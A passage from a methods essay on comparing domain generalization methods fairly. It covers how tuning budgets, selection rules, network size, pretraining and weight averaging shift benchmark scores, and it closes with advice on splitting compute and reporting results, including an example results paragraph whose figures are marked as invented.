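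Plain PGrad scored 69.3 on OfficeHome. ERM with a learning rate of about 0.000015 would move the weights by a similar amount, but only about 12% of DomainBed's draws for ERM had a rate that low. Running ERM at that rate would show how much of the gain comes from smaller steps rather than better directions.

*Moment Alignment* passes the first check because it ran every method in its main comparison itself. It proposes CMA, which penalises differences between domains in the slope and curvature of the loss. The comparison took 1,260 runs, covering four methods and 21 target domains, with five settings and three runs of each. The paper acknowledges that five settings may be too few for the methods to reach their full potential, but calls the comparison fair because the same limit applies to all of them.

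Equal small budgets can still favour ERM because it has fewer settings to tune than CMA. The budget therefore gives more reason to doubt a finding that CMA is no better than ERM than a finding that CMA is better.

The selection rule matters more for this paper. Averaged over five datasets, CMA leads ERM by 2.3 points with oracle selection (71.5 to 69.2) but by only 0.2 with training-domain validation (68.3 to 68.1). The main text reports the oracle scores. Colored MNIST alone accounts for 1.6 of the 2.3 points. On PACS, CMA leads by 1.4 points with oracle selection and 1.0 with training-domain validation.

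The paper's comparison of CMA with HGP, an earlier method that aligns nearly the same quantities, is also a useful test of how much such scores vary. The two methods were expected to perform similarly, but under training-domain validation CMA scored 80.5 on PACS and HGP 77.5, and CMA was 2.0 points ahead over all five datasets. The paper suggests several reasons, including the uncertainty of the search, a different way of computing the curvature, and a delay before the penalties were switched on, which only CMA used. A 0.2-point lead over ERM is therefore very weak evidence of a real improvement, since two such similar methods can differ by 2.0 points.

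The stated aim of *Moment Alignment* is to support a theory, not to show that CMA beats existing algorithms, so its argument doesn't depend on that lead. Five trials may well be enough for that purpose.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* has the opposite strengths. Its 240 runs leave little reason to suspect careless tuning of its own method, but its baseline score is copied from someone else's experiment. On PACS, the new method scored 84.6 against the baseline's 85.5. Two of the six ERM scores collected above are lower than 84.6, so the copied baseline is no more reliable as evidence of a loss than it would be as evidence of a gain.

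If a setting is chosen only once, the number of trials per target domain is no longer a concern, but it still matters which data was used to choose it. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* chose its two weights on PACS, which could have inflated its PACS score in particular.

### Network, augmentation and pretraining

Differences in tuning often affect scores less than differences in the network or its pretraining. Each row of the next table, except the last, shows how ERM's score changes when one thing changes.

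| Change | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 | +6.4 | +1.7 | +6.5 |
| Random crops, flips and colour changes added | +2.3 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out instead of training-domain validation | −2.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Pretraining on over a billion weakly labelled images | +4.2 | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| Microsoft's pretraining on four visual tasks | +4.8 | −0.7 | +6.0 |
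| Pretraining without labels | −1.2 | −0.2 | −8.2 |
| Training only the last layer | −18.0 | −1.1 | +2.4 |
| *For comparison: CORAL instead of ERM* | *+0.7* | *+1.3* | *+2.2* |

The first three rows and the last come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The two rows with extra pretraining data come from Thomas and colleagues, and the two below those come from Yu and colleagues.

Network size is the easiest of these to overlook, because both names contain "ResNet". In the DomainBed paper, the average rises by 3.8 points, from 62.8 to 66.6, with the larger network. This understates the effect because the average includes the two MNIST datasets, which use a separate small network in both cases. Over the other five datasets, the gain is 5.3 points.

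This affects the DomainBed paper's own conclusion that ERM slightly beat the best earlier results on four datasets, averaging 81.9 to their 81.6. With a ResNet-18, ERM would have averaged only 78.2. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their larger network, a ResNet-50, is one reason ERM did so well, since some of the earlier work used a ResNet-18. The comparison on PACS was fairer because RSC, like some other recent methods, also used a ResNet-50.

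The same check also prevents readers from underrating a method. *Moment Alignment* used a small vision transformer, with which ERM scored only 79.5 on PACS and CMA scored 80.5. A reader who compared CMA's score with published ResNet-50 results would conclude that it was five points worse than ERM, when it was one point better on the same model.

Augmentation is a less obvious cause because it raises accuracy on some datasets and lowers it on others. Without it, ERM scored 83.2 on PACS, 78.6 on VLCS and 67.7 on OfficeHome. A new method tested without augmentation would therefore beat the standard DomainBed baseline by more than a point on VLCS and OfficeHome, and fall 2.3 points below it on PACS, even if the method itself had no effect.

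A method can appear to generalise well between domains when it has mainly preserved what the network learned in pretraining. Yu and colleagues tested this with *linear probing*, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only its last layer. On OfficeHome, linear probing scored 67.9, compared with 65.5 for training the whole network. This 2.4-point gain is as large as CORAL's.

The effect varies with how closely the target resembles ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured this resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the distributions of features in two sets of images. On OfficeHome, linear probing wins by 4.0 points on real-world images, where the distance is 57, but loses by 0.8 points on clipart, where it is 92. PACS sketches are much further from ImageNet, at 210, and linear probing loses by 31.2 points on them.

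They also froze the network in stages. Accuracy rose as they froze more layers on four photographic or artistic target domains, including real-world images from OfficeHome. A penalty that only discourages the network from changing could therefore raise OfficeHome scores for reasons unrelated to differences between the source domains. It would be sensible to compare the method with linear probing, or with ERM at a low learning rate, before crediting such a gain to a theory about invariance.

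Yu and colleagues interpret these results as a leak of test information through the ImageNet labels, and recommend pretraining without labels. This suits researchers who want to study what networks learn from the source domains, but it suits practitioners less well, because the recommended weights lower ERM's accuracy on OfficeHome by 8.2 points. Yu and colleagues accept that anyone who mainly wants high test accuracy should use the strongest pretraining available.

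Rankings changed considerably under the new pretraining. Among ten methods, RSC rose from seventh to second with both new networks, and SagNet fell from fourth to ninth. On OfficeHome, CORAL led ERM by 2.2 points with the usual ResNet-50 and by 5.3 with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, but trailed it by 0.2 with a vision transformer pretrained without labels.

Pretraining may not explain all of the reshuffling. Most scores in the old ranking came from DomainBed, and the other published scores came from the papers that introduced *SWAD* and another method, Fishr. The new rankings come from a single group's 10-trial searches, so part of the reshuffling could come from replacing copied baselines with newly run ones. Either way, a method's lead with one network is weak evidence that it will lead with another.

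### Gains that held up

Weight averaging, as in SWAD, is the clearest example of a method whose gains other groups have reproduced. Yu and colleagues ranked SWAD first of ten methods whether the models had the usual pretraining, pretraining without labels, or no pretraining. The table gives its lead over ERM in points.

| SWAD compared with | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
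| DomainBed's ERM | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| ERM in SWAD's own search | 3.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| ERM rerun by Yu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Same, vision transformer | 2.3 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The first two rows use the same published SWAD scores and differ only in the baseline. On DomainNet, the copied baseline more than doubles the apparent gain, from 2.5 points to 5.6, largely because SWAD trained for three times as long there. But copying a baseline doesn't always favour the new method, since on PACS SWAD looks worse against the copied baseline than against its own.

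SWAD leads in all 16 comparisons. In the two reruns, ERM and SWAD had the same 10-trial budget, and both used a cosine learning-rate schedule. Lowering the learning rate already reduces the late-training fluctuations that weight averaging is meant to remove, so this was a fairly demanding test of SWAD. The leads on VLCS could be chance, since the ResNet-50 scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, but on OfficeHome SWAD led by 5.3 points in the rerun (62.6 ± 0.1 against 57.3 ± 0.3 for ERM).

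Thomas and colleagues also tested SWAD with the usual pretraining. Their scores were 87.8 on PACS, 78.8 on VLCS, 69.8 on OfficeHome and 46.0 on DomainNet, each within 0.8 points of the originally published score. By contrast, RSC's published score on PACS was 2.6 points above its score when rerun in DomainBed.

One reason for the difference may be that SWAD has no penalty weight whose value strongly affects its results. Its other settings control when averaging starts and stops, and they were the same for all five datasets, except that one was slightly lower for VLCS. Such a method performs almost as well when another group searches with a smaller budget. Arpit and colleagues also used weight averaging to beat ordinary ERM, though they combined six networks as well.

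Once weight averaging is known to work, the baseline should use it too. Thomas and colleagues, for example, tested both AdaClust and ERM with SWAD. The table shows AdaClust's lead over ERM in each case.

| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weight averaging | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| With weight averaging for both | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

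AdaClust's average lead shrinks by more than two thirds when it is compared with the stronger baseline. The comparison is imperfect because the results in the two rows come from different clustering settings and possibly different selection rules. AdaClust and weight averaging may also correct some of the same errors, in which case AdaClust would still be useful to someone who couldn't average weights. But ERM with averaging scored 66.5 over the five datasets and AdaClust without it scored 64.9, so averaging is the better choice for anyone using only one of the two.

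## Dividing a limited compute budget and reporting the result

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new method with one penalty weight beats ERM on PACS, and has enough compute for 60 runs per method and target domain, or 480 runs in total. The researcher will use training-domain validation and must decide how many of the 60 runs to put into each search and how many times to repeat the search. Omi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between trying more configurations, which improves the chance of finding a good one, and rerunning a good configuration to measure how much its score varies.

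### Three ways to spend 60 runs

The model of selection and target scores gives the expected result of each way of dividing the budget. The table assumes that target accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across trials, and uses two values for the correlation $r$ between target accuracy and the selection score. The gain is measured relative to an average trial, and both columns are in points for one target domain.

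| Division | Gain, $r = 0.3$ | Standard error, $r = 0.3$ | Gain, $r = 0.8$ | Standard error, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trials × 12 repeats | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.86 | 0.46 |
| 20 trials × 3 repeats | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.99 | 0.85 |
| 60 trials × 1 repeat | 1.39 | 1.93 | 3.71 | 1.40 |

With a correlation of 0.3, running 60 trials per search instead of five raises the expected accuracy by only 0.7 points and more than triples the standard error. With a correlation of 0.8, the gain is almost 1.9 points, so the larger search is the better choice for someone who mainly wants a good model.

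A comparison is different because both methods benefit from a larger search. If they benefit equally, the gap between them stays the same and the extra trials only make the estimate of it less precise. If they don't, the gap depends on the size of the search, and each division of the budget tests which method is better after a search of that size.

For example, suppose the new method's average trial is one point worse than ERM's, but its standard deviation is 3 points instead of 2. With a correlation of 0.8, it trails ERM by 0.1 points after five trials, leads by 0.5 after 20 and leads by 0.9 after 60. With a correlation of 0.3, it trails after five, 20 and 60 trials. A researcher who repeats a five-trial search 12 times can therefore get a precise estimate of the difference, but the estimate applies only to five-trial searches.

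### The smallest gain each division can detect

Bouthillier and colleagues give the size that an observed difference needs before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. With $k$ repeats per method, it has to exceed

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}}$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of single results, and $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

The PACS result is an average over four target domains. If the errors in the four domains are independent, the average has half the standard error of a single domain. If the two methods' errors are also independent and equally large, the difference between the methods has √2 times the standard error of either average. The standard errors in the previous table therefore have to be multiplied by 0.71 to give the standard error of this difference.

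A true gain exactly at the threshold would go undetected half the time, since noise is as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. A true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected in 80% of experiments.

| Division | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference | True gain detected 80% of the time | Same, with $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
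| 20 × 3 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 60 × 1 | 1.36 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

These figures apply when the spread between searches is known. A researcher who has to estimate it from three PACS averages per method needs the higher t-test threshold, which raises the 2.2 points for the 20 × 3 division to about 3.0. The correction is small with 12 repeats, but the researcher can't estimate the spread from a single repeat.

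Many published gains are about one point, and only the 5 × 12 division has a good chance of detecting a gain that small. The 20 × 3 division matches DomainBed's budget, so its scores are easier to compare with published ones, but it would usually miss a one-point gain.

The independence assumption may be too optimistic. If the errors in the four domains have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because their searches share a data split, the standard error rises by 26%, from 1.1 to 1.4 points. Drawing new hyperparameters and a new split for each target domain reduces this correlation. The final analysis can also avoid the assumption by taking the standard error of the per-repeat PACS averages, which includes the effect of any correlation between domains.

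More repeats are not always better. Running the 29 repeats that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend would leave only two trials per search, the budget Wang and colleagues used for PGrad. With 30 repeats of two trials and a correlation of 0.3, the researcher could detect a gain of 0.7 points, but selection would improve on an average trial by only 0.3 points, so the comparison would hardly test tuning.

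The organisers of AlgoPerf, a benchmark of how quickly training algorithms bring networks to a target score, had to make a similar choice. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) set out the original design of five searches of 20 trials each, at an estimated 23,223 hours per submission. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which kept the five searches but cut each one to five trials. Even so, scoring all the submissions took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs.

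The cut seems sensible for a competition that has to rank its entrants. Several submissions reached the target for one image task in at least one of their five searches, but only one submission did so reliably. A single larger search could have made some of the others look successful.

### Saving runs, and what each saving risks

*DomainLab* (Sun, Feistner and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that can sample one pool of hyperparameter sets for several methods. In the example, ERM and the new method would try the same learning rates, batch sizes, dropout values and weight decays, and the new method would also draw its penalty weight. If the pool contains an unusually good learning rate, both methods can use it.

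Sharing draws makes each run more informative, though it doesn't directly reduce the number of runs. If the two methods' results have a correlation of $c$, the standard error of their difference is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of repeats would.

If every repeat uses the same pool of hyperparameter configurations, the error bar leaves out the variation that comes from which configurations were drawn. Each repeat should therefore use a new pool. Searching the same range for every method can also favour one of them, for instance if a new penalty needs a lower learning rate than ERM does.

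If both methods train on the same new split in each repeat, the researcher can use a paired test. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, but with three repeats it helps only if the correlation between the two methods' scores exceeds 0.58. With 12 repeats, the threshold falls to about 0.11, which is another advantage of the 5 × 12 division. Reusing one split for every repeat would be a mistake, because the result might hold only for that split.

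A researcher could reuse settings across target domains by running a 20-trial search with photo as the target, then training one network for each of the other targets with the winning settings. That takes 23 runs per repeat instead of 80.

Reusing one set of hyperparameters for all four PACS targets saves compute but leaks target information, because the researcher uses labelled sketches to help choose settings that are then reused with sketch as the target. One unlucky choice also affects all four scores, so averaging over domains removes less noise.

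The settings may also fit the other domains badly. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports AlgoPerf results for algorithms that had to use one configuration on nine tasks, and the highest-ranked submission reached the target on only six. The nine tasks range from translation to reconstructing medical scans, so sharing settings should do less harm on PACS, but sketches and photos could still favour different settings.

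A similar problem arises when researchers reuse settings across methods. *SWAD* combined its weight averaging with SAM, an optimiser that looks for solutions where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. The combination averaged 65.5 over five datasets, compared with 66.9 for weight averaging with ERM. The paper suggests that SAM makes the averaged networks too similar, but poor tuning could also explain the gap, because the combination used SAM's default hyperparameters without a new search.

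Some papers search only a small grid, such as the 18-point grid in *SWAD*. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) tried only two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0001, alongside small grids for each method's own settings. This made it feasible to test 1,040 combinations of methods and networks, in 410,400 runs. But the best learning rate for some methods may lie between or outside those values, and readers can't tell from the results. Grid points also aren't independent random draws, which the formulas for the expected best score assume.

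Resampling lets a researcher estimate the result of a 20-trial search, or any smaller one, from the same 60 finished trials. The researcher ranks the 60 trials by source accuracy and takes a weighted average of their target accuracies, using the weights from the unbiased estimator of the expected best score. For a 20-trial search, the top-ranked trial gets a weight of 1/3 because a third of all possible sets of 20 contain it. The next two get 0.23 and 0.15.

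This uses more information than splitting the 60 runs into three groups and keeping three winners. With a correlation of 0.3, it lowers the standard error for one target domain from 1.12 to about 0.9 points. Dodge and colleagues note that a formula of this kind is also more accurate than drawing random subsets, which adds its own sampling error.

Resampling requires source accuracies that are comparable across trials, which is doubtful if the trials held back different images. If all 60 trials share one split, the estimate depends partly on which images that split happened to hold back. The resampled subsets overlap, so 1,000 resampled searches don't justify an error bar that treats them as 1,000 independent results. Resampling also can't replace a larger search, since its estimate for 60 trials is just the score of one network.

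In the example, the best plan for a method with an expected gain of about one point is probably 12 repeats of five trials. Each repeat uses a new split and new draws, which both methods share. If the researcher expects the penalty to need a long search, three repeats of 20 trials fit the question better, although they can reliably detect only a larger gain.

### What to report

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best-performing hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges. Reporting may have improved since then. A reader who has only the best settings can retrain the final network but can't repeat the search or judge how much its result depended on luck.

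A report on the PACS comparison should include the following.

- The range and distribution of each hyperparameter, and the evidence behind them. A range based on earlier target scores gives a method an advantage that the official search doesn't reveal. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for models that analyse satellite and other geographic data, requires reasons for each search space and may flag those that are too closely fitted to single datasets.

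- The number of trials for each method, including pilot runs. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with fewer trials wins, a larger budget for it would not change the conclusion. If the method with more trials wins, the budget may be the reason. (On PACS, this assumes that extra trials help on average, which requires a positive correlation between source and target accuracy.)

- The selection rule, for checkpoints as well as for trials. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* picks checkpoints by source accuracy but uses the oracle for model selection, so naming only one rule would mislead readers. It also describes its search both as 20 random trials and as a grid, which leaves the actual procedure unclear.

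- Everything that changes from one repeat to the next. *GEO-Bench-2* asks for one search of at most 16 trials and then five reruns of the winner, so its error bars leave out luck in the search.

- The score for each number of trials, because the better method can depend on the budget. The confidence bands from Lourie and colleagues can show how uncertain the curve is.

- The source and target accuracy of every trial. Other researchers can then estimate the correlation, test another selection rule or calculate the result of a smaller search. In Napoli and Borin's tests across datasets, the training method ERM++ scored 0.8 points above ERM after selection, though that difference was not significant. Averaged over all of its runs, it scored 0.8 points below. Someone who plans to use it without much tuning needs to know both figures.

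- The number of failed runs and how the analysis treats them. Replacing each failure with a new draw gives an unstable method extra trials. AlgoPerf assigns an infinite time to a run that misses its target, and this strict rule affects the ranking. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, a version of Muon moved from sixth place to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12% easier.

- Oracle results, in a separate and clearly labelled place, with the number of times the researcher checked target accuracy. Napoli and Borin found that source validation achieved only 53% of the gain available to an oracle across datasets, and 26% across phone positions. They evaluated each run 100 times, so if the oracle could choose any of those checkpoints, part of its advantage was probably luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another safeguard, which is to add random noise to the target accuracy before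 the researcher sees it.

### A model results paragraph

The results of the example comparison could be reported as follows. All the figures, including the pilot runs, are invented.

> We compared the new method with ERM on PACS, using a ResNet-50 and 240 runs per method. For each target domain, we ran 12 searches of five trials, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits each time. Both methods used the same splits and the same draws of the four hyperparameters they share, from DomainBed's ranges. We drew the penalty weight from 0.01 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, and fixed this range after 30 pilot runs on VLCS, before any run on PACS. We selected the trial with the highest accuracy on held-out source images and used its final checkpoint. ERM scored 84.1 ± 0.3 and the new method 85.3 ± 0.4, where ± is the standard error over 12 repeats. The mean paired difference was 1.2 points,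 with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.1. The difference was 1.5 points on art, 0.9 on cartoon, 0.1 on photo and 2.3 on sketch. It averaged 0.3 points after one trial, 1.0 after three and 1.2 after five, and we did not test longer searches. Seven runs of the new method and none of ERM failed to train. We counted the failed runs as trials and did not replace them. With oracle selection, which evaluated each trial once on labelled target images, ERM scored 85.7 and the new method 86.8. We have published the source and target accuracy of all 480 runs.
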